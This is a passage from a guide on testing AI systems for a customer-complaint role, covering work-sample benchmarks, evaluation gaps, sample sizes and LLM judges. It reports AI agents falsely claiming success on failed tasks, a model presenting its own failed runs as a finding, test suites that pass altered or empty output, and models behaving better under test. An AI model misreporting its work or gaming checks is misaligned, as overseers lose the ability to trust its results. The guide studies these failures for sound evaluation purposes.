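Some of these reasons don't apply to AI systems. A configuration doesn't get bored with refund emails, and it doesn't improve at them unless someone changes it or gives it a memory. So a work sample might predict an AI system's performance better than it predicts a person's. There seems to be no published study that correlates AI systems' scores on a work sample with their later performance in a live role, so the retailer shouldn't count on a correlation like the 0.77 in the invented example.

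### GDPval: professional tasks judged by professionals

The best-known collection of work samples for AI is OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 mainly digital occupations, chosen for having the largest total wages within each of the nine sectors that individually contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product made by a human expert. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks.

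Other experts in the same occupation graded work on the published tasks by comparing unlabelled products from models and people. The graders could sometimes guess the source, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each result.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the 2025 paper. Experts rated 47.6% of its products as good as or better than the human expert's. It stood out for appearance, such as the layout of slides, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy and following instructions. The overall percentage doesn't show this difference, which matters to a buyer whose work consists of plain-text emails.

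The scores also depended on the configuration. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when the researchers gave it a longer prompt with instructions to check its files for errors and faulty layout. They ran Claude through its own user interface so it could use its file-creation tools, and gave the OpenAI models web search and a tool for running code.

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much time a model would save at a given win rate. On the published tasks, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If the expert tries a model once and does the task from scratch whenever the model's attempt is worse, the expected time is the model's few minutes, plus 109, plus 404 multiplied by the chance that the attempt is worse. With GPT-5, which had a win rate of 39%, the total is about 360 minutes, a small saving. With GPT-4o,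 at 12.5%, it is about 464 minutes, so the expert would have been faster without the model. The win rate has to exceed about 27% for trying the model first to save time. This calculation leaves out the harm from serious mistakes, which experts found in roughly 3% of the cases where GPT-5 had lost to the human. Insulting a customer was one of their examples of a serious mistake.

According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), newer models soon caught up with the human experts. GPT-5.2 matched them shortly after the benchmark's release, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably passed them. Yet AI's economic effects were still modest at the time. Epoch AI's explanation for the mismatch is that benchmark tasks need to be tidy and self-contained, while real work is often neither.

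An experiment in the GDPval paper supports this explanation. The researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people, all of which are involved in answering complaints.

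A different selection of real work can give a very different result. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Claude Opus 4.8, a later version of the model that had probably passed the experts on GDPval, scored 8.3%. Both tests use real professional work and human judges, so a buyer needs to know which work a test contains as well as whether it is "real-world".

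### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI avoided the problem of choosing work for everyone by testing models on its own staff's work. In its first attempt, in February 2026, one of its researchers picked three tasks: rebuilding an interactive economic model, writing an article from survey data, and moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. He spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI systems to do each one, and none of the results was good enough to use. The systems did worst at moving the article, which he considered boring grunt work. People who choose test tasks by how hard they find them may therefore leave out the ones that AI systems fail.

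Epoch AI ran a larger test in October, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research on data centres. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Models in this test had to find and interpret much of what they needed, as an employee does.

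The graders used the standard Epoch AI applies to its employees, where 100% means the organisation could hand the task over. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They count this as a failure because a manager would have rejected each of those tasks or sent it back for revision. They also warn that a score of 65% does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements first.

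One of the failures shows why someone who knows the work has to read the results. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A grader who checked only that the experiment had run and that the report contained a finding could have missed the mistake.

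Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general index of benchmark results. Leading a general index therefore did not guarantee that a model could do the organisation's own work.

With only 11 tasks, as in October, even a large gap between two models can be hard to interpret. In an invented example, one model beats another by 15 points on average, and the gap has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. The standard error of the average gap is then 25 divided by the square root of 11, or about 7.5 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 30 points.

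A model can also be good at one kind of work and bad at another. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but reports that it is bad at software engineering. The overall ranking could therefore mislead a software company. None of the fields in GDPx resembles answering complaints, so the retailer would still have to test its own finalists.

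### What a score leaves unchecked

A test can use realistic tasks and still check only part of the result. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) propose a one-page record that shows when a test does this. It has four fields, shown here with entries for the retailer's email test.

| Field | What it records | The retailer's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work the test is meant to represent | Settling refund requests and complaints by email |
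| Tested setting | The materials, tools and role the system has, and the point in the process where it starts | A new email, the returns policy, a copy of the order system and the courier's records. The system sends replies without review |
| Required work product | What the work must leave behind for the next person or system | A reply, a correct refund entry where one is due, and a referral with reasons where staff must take over |
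| Evaluated result | The parts of that product the score checks | The reply, the refund entry and the recipient of the referral |

The third and fourth entries differ because the score doesn't check the reasons in the referral. Hua and colleagues have a rule for deciding whether such an omission matters. If the task instructions or the benchmark's stated purpose require something that the score ignores, the test has an evaluation gap, and the developers should either add the check or claim less for the score. If the requirement comes only from the wider workflow, the omission is a scope boundary. The score is still valid for what the developers claimed, but nobody should use it to support a broader claim.

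The retailer's own standard requires a referral to include reasons, so not scoring them is an evaluation gap. The test also doesn't measure whether the customer shops there again, which is a scope boundary as long as the retailer doesn't describe the score as a measure of customer loyalty.

Hua and colleagues found gaps in all three of the benchmarks they examined. One GDPval task required a risk assessment form for government grants that covered every type of applicant, but the task's public scoring guide left out that requirement. OfficeQA Pro is meant to test whether a model can find answers in US Treasury documents, but graders check only whether the final number is right, so a model that remembered the number would score as well as one that found it.

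Their most detailed evidence comes from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. One of its tasks is to write a program that uploads a list of users to online storage. Six automatic tests check that the program runs and uploads a non-empty file in the right format to the right place. The researchers wrote three faulty versions of the program. The first uploaded five made-up users, the second uploaded only the first user on the list, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. One extra check, which compared the uploaded rows with the original list, caught all three and passed the correct program.

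They then read the test code for all 25 public tasks of this type, which involve connecting cloud and business services. The tests checked everything in the result that should have come from the source data in 12 tasks, some of it in 10, and none of it in 3. A program could therefore alter the data in the other 13 tasks and still pass. Two of the researchers classified the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of them before settling the rest.

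Of the 13 tasks with gaps, 11 produced collections of records, while 10 of the 12 fully checked tasks produced a single record or value. In one of the worst cases, a program was supposed to archive customer support tickets. One version passed all 14 tests without opening the ticket system. It uploaded an empty table and reported that it had archived zero tickets.

The researchers ran altered programs for only two tasks and judged the others from the test code. Their audit shows what the tests would accept, but not how often AI systems submit altered data, so it's unclear how much the published scores overstate performance. AI systems may also report success on tasks they have failed. Zapier, which sells office automation software, runs a benchmark in which an agent must complete tasks across several business applications and pass every check. *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* reports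 that, in one analysis, the agent wrongly claimed success in 72% of its failures with Claude Opus, 84% with GPT-5.4 and 91% with Gemini.

A grader who reads only the reply would therefore miss many failures. If a configuration writes "I have refunded $40 to your card", the retailer has to check the order system to see whether it refunded $40 to the right customer, and only once. The retailer should also check that no other order changed.

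### Building the retailer's test

The retailer can take its test emails from the past year's mail, which it has already sorted into four kinds. It should draw them at random within each kind and across all the months. If staff choose the emails, they will tend to pick the ones they remember, which are rarely typical. A memorable case such as the heater that scorched a carpet still belongs in the test, but as a separate check that doesn't count towards the percentages.

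A random sample of 200 emails would contain only about 4 attempted frauds. With a true pass rate of 80%, the standard error on 4 emails is 20 percentage points, so the retailer would learn almost nothing about how well a candidate handles fraud. The retailer can instead include more of the rare kinds of email, then calculate the overall pass rate by multiplying each kind's pass rate by its share of the real mail and adding up the results. The next table shows invented results for two finalists.

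| Kind of email | Share of real mail | Emails in the test | Passed by finalist 1 | Passed by finalist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine refund | 70% | 80 | 76 (95%) | 78 (97.5%) |
| Disputed delivery | 20% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 45 (90%) |
| Safety or legal complaint | 8% | 40 | 38 (95%) | 32 (80%) |
| Attempted fraud | 2% | 30 | 24 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| All, unweighted | | 200 | 89% | 89.5% |
| All, weighted by share of real mail | | | 91.7% | 94.3% |

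Finalist 1's weighted score is 0.70 × 95 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.08 × 95 + 0.02 × 80, or 91.7%, which is the share of real emails the retailer could expect it to handle correctly. The unweighted 89% doesn't estimate this share, because it depends on how many emails of each kind the retailer included in the test.

Oversampling makes the overall figure slightly less precise, because fewer of the test emails are routine refunds. For finalist 1, the standard error of the weighted pass rate is about 2.1 points, compared with 1.9 for 200 emails drawn in proportion to the real mail. But the standard error for fraud falls from 20 points to about 7.

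Finalist 2 handles more emails correctly overall but mishandles four times as many safety and legal complaints. At the error costs from the job analysis, finalist 1's failures would cost about $115,000 per 10,000 emails and finalist 2's about $341,000. The retailer should test more safety complaints before relying on this difference, because the 15-point gap in pass rates has a standard error of about 7 points.

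Each configuration needs the documents and tools it would have in the job. It should work in a copy of the order system, where it can enter refunds without paying anyone, and its replies should go to the graders instead of real customers. The retailer also has to restore each order in the copy to its state when the email arrived. Otherwise, the record might show that an employee issued a refund the next day, and the configuration could read the answer.

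It's easy to accidentally make the test simpler than the job. For example, someone preparing a test case about a disputed delivery might attach the courier's photograph to the email. In real use, the configuration would have to determine that it needed the photograph and then find it, but the test would no longer cover this step. Results on the shortened GDPval requests suggest that such help can raise scores considerably.

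Before anyone sees a candidate's reply, an experienced employee should write down what a correct response to each email would contain. The staff's original replies are a useful starting point, but some of them were wrong. The retailer also needs a separate set of emails for adjusting prompts, so that the adjustments don't inflate the test scores.

### How many emails are enough?

Suppose the retailer gives each of two configurations 60 emails. One passes 48, or 80%, and the other passes 42, or 70%. The standard error of the 10-point gap depends on whether both answered the same emails.

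If each configuration answered its own random set of 60, the samples are independent. The variance of each pass rate is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the pass rate and n the number of emails, and the variances add up. The standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2/60 + 0.7 × 0.3/60) ≈ 0.079

or about 7.9 points. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, so the true gap could be anywhere from 5 points in favour of the weaker scorer to 25 points in favour of the stronger one.

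If both answered the same 60 emails, some emails are hard for both and others are easy for both. These say nothing about which is better, and the comparison depends only on the emails where one passes and the other fails. Suppose there are 12 of these, and the first configuration wins 9 of them and the second wins 3. The gap is still (9 − 3)/60, or 10 points, but its standard error is now

√(12 − (9 − 3)²/60)/60 ≈ 0.056

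or about 5.6 points. Using the same emails costs nothing extra and makes the comparison much more precise. It still doesn't settle the matter. If the two configurations were equally good, a split of 9 to 3 or a more lopsided one would occur about 15% of the time by chance.

The next table shows how many emails the retailer would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes that the better configuration passes 80% of emails and that, when both configurations answer the same emails, their results differ on a fifth of them.

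| True gap in pass rates | Both answer the same emails | Each answers its own set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 | 290 each |
| 5 points | 620 | 1,090 each |
| 2 points | 3,900 | 6,500 each |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many emails. A test of 200 emails can therefore find large differences between systems, but it is poor at ranking those with similar scores. When two finalists are within a few points of each other, the retailer may do better to choose the cheaper one than to pay for thousands more graded replies.

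Passing all 40 safety and legal complaints is not enough to rule out rare but serious failures. A configuration that fails 7% of such complaints would still pass 40 in a row about one time in twenty, and with 800 of them a month, it would fail about 56. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence, the retailer would need about 300 complaints without a single failure. It may not have that many old ones, and 50 complaints about the same faulty heater would be much weaker evidence than 50 about different products.

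A configuration can also answer the same email correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the retailer should run each email more than once, but repeat runs can't replace more emails. Suppose a configuration passes 80% of the time, and five-eighths of the variance in its results comes from differences between emails and the rest from differences between runs. With 60 emails and one run each, the standard error of its pass rate is about 5.2 points. Running each email five times reduces this to 4.3 points. Running 300 different emails once each requires the same number of replies and reduces it to 2.3 points.

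Repeat runs are useful mainly because they help explain the failures. One configuration may pass the same 48 of 60 emails every time and fail the other 12. Another may have an 80% chance of passing each email. Their average pass rates are equal, but the first has a specific weakness, perhaps a misread clause in the returns policy, which the retailer may be able to fix with a line in the prompt. The second is unpredictable, so customers with the same complaint will get different answers.

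### Cost, ageing and narrow coverage

Work samples are expensive compared with leaderboards, which are free to read. GDPval's grading required nine expert comparisons for each of its 220 published tasks, or 1,980 per model, and Epoch AI guesses that the whole project cost millions of dollars. An employer testing people may also need equipment, trained observers, and applicants who already know the job well enough to attempt it.

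The retailer's costs would be far lower because its tasks are short. If four finalists answer 200 emails each and a grader spends three minutes on every reply, grading takes 40 hours and costs $1,200 at $30 an hour, not counting repeat runs. Building a safe copy of the order system will probably cost more, though the retailer can reuse it in every later test. A 2% error rate on every kind of email would cost the retailer about $37,000 a month. The objection is stronger for a firm that wants AI to write long reports, which may each take hours to judge, or for a small shop that receives 50 emails a month.

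Work samples for AI also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart in one try most of the time. This is a problem for researchers who want to track progress over the years, but it is partly good news for a buyer, who can hand over any task that every candidate passes. Epoch AI now partly automates its chart-making. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a test that compares a model's work with a human's need not have an upper limit, because the evaluator can replace the human's work with a stronger model's.

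The retailer has a steady supply of new test material in its inbox, but keeping the right answers up to date is a larger problem. If it extends the returns period from 30 days to 60, the written standards for many old emails will be wrong, and a configuration that applies the new policy correctly will lose marks until someone updates the standards.

The last objection is that work samples cover too little. GDPval's published tasks correspond to 208 of the 1,470 tasks (14%) that O\*NET lists for the occupations it covers. Benchmark developers also disagree about what to include. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, because they expect AI revenue to concentrate in a few fields where the best models are worth their price. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. This makes sense for tracking the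 most advanced models, but it makes GDPx less useful to an insurer.

Narrowness matters less to a buyer filling a single role, because the retailer doesn't need to know how its configuration would design a chip. But the configuration will have to handle emails unlike any in the sample, such as the first complaints about a new product, and a general benchmark may help predict how well it would do so. Roth and his co-authors found a correlation of 0.32 between people's work sample scores and their mental ability scores, so the two measure partly different things. If the work sample has a validity of 0.33 and the ability test 0.31, their combined validity is roughly 0.39. The gain may be smaller for AI systems, whose scores on different tests tend to be more closely related, and smaller still among finalists already selected by benchmark score.

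A sample of single emails also doesn't test how a configuration responds when the customer writes back. It may correctly refuse a late return, then give in after a second, angrier message. To test this, employees could play the customer in a few dozen exchanges, working from a written description of what the customer wants and what evidence they have. These exchanges take longer to run and grade than single emails, so the retailer might save them for the two or three finalists.

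## Structured trials and reliable scoring

A work sample produces hundreds of replies, and someone has to score each one. Psychologists learned how much scoring matters by studying job interviews, where two interviewers can reach opposite conclusions about the same applicant.

### Why structured interviews predict better

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind and forms an overall impression. Applicants answer different questions, so their answers are hard to compare, and the interviewer may not remember them well. Judge, Higgins and Cable (2000) describe an experiment in which managers watched a 20-minute videotaped interview and then answered 20 factual questions about it. On average, they got 10 right.

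In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions, which come from the job analysis. The interviewer scores the answers on an anchored rating scale, which gives written examples of what earns each score. Often several interviewers score separately before they compare notes. Michael Campion, David Palmer and James Campion identified 15 such elements of structure in 1997. The three concluded that few ideas in 80 years of interview research had more support than the idea that structure makes interviews more reliable and valid (cited in Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt, 2012).

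*Personnel Selection*, a university course outline, lists older validity estimates of 0.44 for structured interviews and 0.33 for unstructured ones. The 2022 revision by Sackett and his co-authors widened the gap, with estimates of 0.42 and 0.19. The older estimates also varied with what the interviewer asked. They were 0.50 for interviews about what applicants would do in a specific situation and 0.29 for interviews meant to assess their personality.

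### Informal trials of AI systems

Most informal trials of AI systems resemble unstructured interviews. Someone types in a few requests, reads the answers and decides which system seems better. AI users call this vibe-testing. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, of whom 82% had vibe-tested models. Most judged the answers by correctness (92%) and clarity (59%), and 41% by how well the answers fitted their work. 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested, which gave them a reason to run their own trials.

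The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, videos and news articles. They concluded that people personalize both what they ask and how they judge the answers. To see how much this matters, they had language models rewrite programming problems as four imaginary users might phrase them, from a beginner to an advanced developer. LLM judges then compared the answers from each user's point of view, although a correct answer always beat an incorrect one.

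For the beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on only 3% of the original problems, but on 77% when the prompts described a beginner's situation and needs. Rewording the prompts without adding this information raised the figure only to 6%, so the information about the user probably made the difference. GPT-5.1 tended to answer briefly by default, while GPT-OSS-20B explained everything like a tutor.

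Colleagues who disagree after informal trials may therefore each be right about their own prompts. The size of the shift is less certain, partly because GPT-5.1 rewrote many of the prompts and was also one of the judges, though the results were mostly similar when another model did the rewriting. Six graduate students checked 32 of the comparisons and agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but the check on the rewritten prompts was inconclusive.

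An organisation can fix the main faults of an informal trial with little effort. Mollick's "job interview", which uses realistic scenarios and repeated runs, is much closer to a structured interview than an informal trial is. Assessors' poor memory is also less of a problem than when they interview people, because the organisation can save every reply and read them side by side.

### How unreliable scores weaken a prediction

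Structure improves prediction partly by making scores more reliable. The attenuation formula shows how much this matters:

observed r = true r × √(predictor reliability × criterion reliability)

Here the true r is the correlation we would see if neither measure contained random error, and reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. Random error spreads the scores out without making the two measures move together more. If a test has a reliability of 0.5, error doubles the variance of its scores, so their standard deviation is √2 times what it would be without error. The correlation is then 1/√2, or √0.5, times its true value. Error in the criterion lowers the correlation in the same way.

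Suppose the true correlation between an interview and job performance is 0.60, one interviewer's scores have a reliability of 0.5, and the supervisor's ratings of performance have a reliability of 0.7. The observed correlation is 0.60 × √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.35. If structuring the interview raises its reliability to 0.8, the observed correlation rises to 0.45. Asking better questions could also raise the true correlation.

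A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for a single rater. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated language models' interpretations of what others had said, and the reliability of individual ratings was between 0.49 and 0.55. Averaging several people's ratings gave acceptable reliability. If raters make independent errors and each has a reliability of r, the average of n raters has a reliability of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), so two raters at 0.5 reach 0.67 and three reach 0.75.

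The retailer needs each configuration's average over 200 emails to be reliable, and that average is more reliable than a single grade. Suppose one finalist should pass on 90% of the emails and another on 80%, and a grader misjudges one reply in ten at random. Their expected scores are 82% and 74%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the better finalist still has the higher expected score.

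Unlike random error, consistent bias doesn't average out. Suppose 90% of the first finalist's replies are good, and 80% of the second's. If the grader judges the first finalist accurately but passes half of the second's bad replies because they are beautifully written, both score 90%. The grader has misjudged only one in ten of the second finalist's replies, but grading a thousand more emails wouldn't correct the error. Buyers should therefore worry more about a grader who favours one system than about one who makes random errors.

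### How well graders agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which two graders give the same verdict, but it can mislead because graders sometimes agree by chance. If two graders each pass a random 90% of replies, they will agree about 82% of the time. Measures such as Cohen's kappa (for two graders) and Krippendorff's alpha (for any number of graders, and for scales as well as pass or fail) correct for chance agreement. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when graders agree only as often as expected by chance.

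Three works allow us to compare LLM judges directly with people. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader for GDPval, the collection of professional tasks. In *PHMForge*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried Claude Sonnet 4.0 as a judge for a benchmark on maintaining industrial machines. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) cites a study that compared several kinds of automated grading with two human annotators.

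| Source | What the graders judged | Measure | Between people | LLM judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Work by models and professionals | Raw agreement | 71% | 66% |
| Li and colleagues | Quality of 30 test scenarios | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.74 to 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Study cited by Caban | Outputs of AI systems | Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.57 |

The LLM judge did worse than people in every row. The GDPval gap looks small partly because the experts often disagreed with each other too. Under that study's scoring method, a grader who called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so 66% is a weaker result than it seems.

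In PHMForge, experts and an LLM judge rated the test scenarios for realism, difficulty and correctness of the answer key; they did not grade an agent's work. The figures therefore need some care when used as Patel and colleagues use them, as evidence that an LLM judge is a weaker rater than the experts it replaces. The judge overrated realism and underrated difficulty, which suggests that it understood the job less well than the experts did. Even the two experts differed by at least two points on a four-point scale for 7 of the 30 scenarios.

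LLM judges do better in some settings. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement with experts of 83% across the 13 studies that reported it. But one judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. A buyer who reads that a judge is "83% accurate" therefore needs to know whether it agreed with the majority of experts or just with at least one.

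### What goes wrong with LLM judges

Adding more raters, a common remedy for an unreliable rater, may not help when the raters are language models. In the study that Caban cites, a panel of three language models had a kappa of 0.43 with the people, below the 0.57 of a single model. Averaging cancels errors only when the raters err independently, and language models may make the same mistakes.

Another remedy is to write a clearer scoring guide. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested this with five LLM judges and three sets of material, revising the guide without consulting any human grades. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that their grades are right.

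A buyer also cannot assume that capable judges are interchangeable. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three models from different companies grade the same 200 samples. When they graded how easily irrelevant material misled a system, their agreement was low, with an alpha of only 0.42. A system's score on that measure would depend heavily on which judge the evaluator picked.

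Self-preference is the bias that matters most for a buyer comparing models. The GDPval grader used GPT-5, and it agreed less with the experts when it graded capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. Part of the drop occurs because strong models' work is harder to tell from a professional's, and the experts also agreed less with one another on it. Some judges prefer longer answers. Judges can also favour whichever answer comes first, so Itzhak and colleagues ran every comparison twice with the order swapped.

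A judge may also treat customers unequally. Caban describes a study of 60 language varieties in which models' agreement with people about toxic language differed systematically between dialects. The retailer should therefore check its judge on emails in non-standard English too.

Caban's own survey suggests that judges agree more when a question requires little interpretation. He and three language models read 55 papers on evaluating AI. They agreed well (alpha 0.83) on which agreement statistic, if any, a paper reported, but less well (alpha 0.37 to 0.54) on questions that required interpretation, such as whether the statistic suited the study's design. The models also had to quote the sentence behind each answer, and about one quotation in ten did not appear in the paper. Twenty-six of the papers reported no agreement statistic, though the share may be lower elsewhere because Caban chose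 the papers partly to illustrate known failings.

A judge is more trustworthy when it answers "Does the reply state the refund amount?" than when it rates helpfulness from 1 to 10. If the result is a record rather than a text, the evaluator may not need a judge. Patel and colleagues point to Gaia2, a benchmark whose checking program compares an agent's actions with a list of required ones. In a test on 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of the runs the program passed deserved to pass, and it passed 95% of all the runs that deserved to. Simple programs are much worse at grading text. In the study that Caban cites, checking whether an answer contained the expected words agreed with human grading barely more often than chance would (a kappa of 0.05).

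### A scoring procedure for the retailer

Suppose four finalists have each answered the retailer's 200 test emails, giving 800 replies. A program can check the refund entries. Grading the text takes a written guide, or rubric, to go with the correct answers that an employee has already written down. For safety and legal complaints, it could be four yes-or-no questions taken from the standard in the job analysis. For qualities that come in degrees, the retailer needs an anchored scale, such as this one for explaining a decision on a disputed delivery:

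| Score | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no reason, or implies that the customer is lying |
| 3 | Gives the correct reason but doesn't say what happens next |
| 5 | Cites the courier's evidence politely, and says what happens next and by when |

Before the real grading starts, employees should try the rubric on about 20 replies from outside the test. If two employees give the same reply a 1 and a 5, the rubric's wording needs work.

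Graders should not know which system wrote a reply. The retailer can remove names and shuffle the order, but style may still reveal the system. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Claude often wrote in the first person. Mixing in some replies by the retailer's own staff makes it harder to guess who wrote each one, and lets the retailer check whether the finalists are better than the people they would replace.

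An LLM judge can then grade all 800 replies using the same rubric. It should quote the words that support each verdict so that a program can confirm they appear in the reply. The judge should come from a developer with no model among the finalists. Two employees separately grade 160 of the replies, 40 from each finalist, and then settle their disagreements. How often they disagreed at first shows how clear the standard is, and their final verdicts are compared with the judge's.

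The employer has to make this comparison separately for each finalist. In the invented results below, the judge passed every reply the employees passed, plus a few more.

| | Replies | Passed by employees | Passed by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finalist 1 | 40 | 34 | 35 |
| Finalist 2 | 40 | 34 | 39 |

The judge agrees with the employees on 74 of the 80 replies, or 92.5%. Chance would produce 79.75% agreement at these pass rates, so kappa is (0.925 − 0.7975) / (1 − 0.7975), or 0.63. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 for scores that decide whether to deploy a system, though two of the three ratings by PHMForge's experts would also fall below it.

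More importantly, the judge puts finalist 2 ahead by 10 points, although the employees found no difference. The judge passed five of finalist 2's six bad replies but only one of finalist 1's six. A split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time by chance, so the employees should grade more of finalist 2's replies before deciding whether the judge is biased.

At the same rates as before, the employees' share of the grading costs $480, compared with $1,200 for one person to grade all 800 replies. The retailer might reasonably do without the judge for a single test of this size. The judge becomes more worthwhile if the retailer repeats the test every few months, as long as employees recheck it whenever it or the finalists change.

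### An AI interviewer that chose models

*You're Hired* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for choosing teams of four language models to work together on school mathematics, programming and questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. In one method, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, interviewed each candidate. It asked four questions on different topics, such as reasoning, code and honesty about uncertainty, and then scored the whole interview from 1 to 10.

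The scale had written anchors. A score of 9 or 10 required technically flawless answers, and a single real inaccuracy meant a 5 or 6. All ten candidates in the first pool still scored 9 or 9.5, although their answers visibly differed in quality. The researchers then told the interviewer to compare anonymous transcripts side by side and look for concrete differences.

Side-by-side comparison is a sensible remedy for lenient scoring, but it shows which candidate is better without showing whether any of them is good enough. An interviewer told to find differences may also invent them. The retailer could use its rubric to decide which finalists are acceptable, and compare replies side by side only to separate those with similar scores.

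In the pool of ten, teams chosen by interview beat the average of five random teams in 9 of 12 comparisons. In a more varied pool of 32, they did so in only 6 of 12, no better than chance. A simpler method is to choose the four models with the best individual scores on practice problems from the task. In the larger pool, teams chosen this way solved 79% to 86% of the mathematics problems, depending on how the members worked together, while teams chosen by interview solved 12% to 67%. On the misconception questions, however, the teams chosen by interview did better every time.

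When the researchers secretly added misaligned models with innocent descriptions to the pool, the interview also kept them out of the team better than any other method. A conversation may reveal faults that don't show up in a score on practice problems.

By the standards of research on people, this interview was only partly structured. It had an anchored scale, but the interviewer made up new questions for each candidate, and the questions covered general ability instead of the team's task. The interviewer was also about as capable as the candidates, since all ten in the first pool were versions of a model much like itself. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well a strong model would interview candidates using fixed questions from a job analysis.

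### Giving a model a human hiring test

In *You Are Rejected!*, Fu and Shi (2025) gave 12 models a personality questionnaire made for human software engineers. The models rated their agreement, from 1 to 9, with statements such as "I long for success" and "I am good at listening to others". Fu and Shi then compared the ratings with reference answers representing what the company wants.

Fu and Shi conclude that all 12 models failed. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the reference answers, with a typical error of 1.6 points and a correlation of 0.78. The other 11 missed by more than 2 points. On the first 78 statements, an applicant who answered 5 to everything without reading the questions would miss by about 2.3 points. Most of the models did about as well as that, and GPT-5-chat, at 2.8, did worse.

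Most of the models leaned towards agreeing, even with statements the company wanted applicants to reject. The company's ideal engineer gives "I long for success" only a 3. The pattern remained when the scale was reversed to make 1 mean agreement, so the models weren't simply picking high numbers. But Fu and Shi gave each model one questionnaire, once, and didn't test whether models with better answers wrote better code, so the results give an employer no reason to reject any of the 12 for a programming job.

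The questionnaire results also don't show what personality a model has, because nobody has established that the questionnaire measures the same thing in models as in people. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. A test has it if members of different groups with the same level of a trait can expect the same score. In the usual statistical model, an answer is the sum of a starting point, a slope multiplied by the trait, and random error. Both the slope and the starting point must be the same across groups. If the starting points differ, candidates from different groups with the same level of the trait can expect different scores.

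Suppose a person of average tolerance answers 5 to "I am a tolerant person", and the answer rises by 1 for each standard deviation of tolerance (these figures are invented). A person who answers 7 is then probably well above average. But if models answer about 7 to nearly every flattering statement, regardless of how they behave in use, then a model of average tolerance also answers about 7, and a more tolerant one answers barely any higher. We could therefore infer almost nothing about a model's tolerance from a 7.

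This kind of failure is plausible because Fu and Shi found that models tended to agree with statements, and that most pairs of models had answers that correlated above 0.7, so the questionnaire barely distinguished between them. A statement can also mean something different when a model answers it. A person who agrees with "I am good at finishing tasks before the deadline" draws on years of deadlines, while a model that has never had a job can only produce a likely answer.

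Aptitude tests raise the same problem. An AI system may lack basic abilities that employers can take for granted in people, so employers can conclude less from its score than from the same score earned by a person.

A test without measurement invariance could still be useful if its scores predicted how well models did a job, but an evaluator would have to show this with data on models rather than people. It would be easier for a retailer that wants a patient system to put angry emails in its work sample and grade the replies for patience.

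## Leaked tests, behaviour under test and checks for misconduct

A configuration's grades on 200 test emails are useful only if it would treat live emails the same way. It may not if it has already seen the test emails and their answers, or if it behaves better in what looks like a test. It may also do something seriously wrong, but so rarely that it never happens in the 200 test emails. Employers have had versions of all these problems with people.

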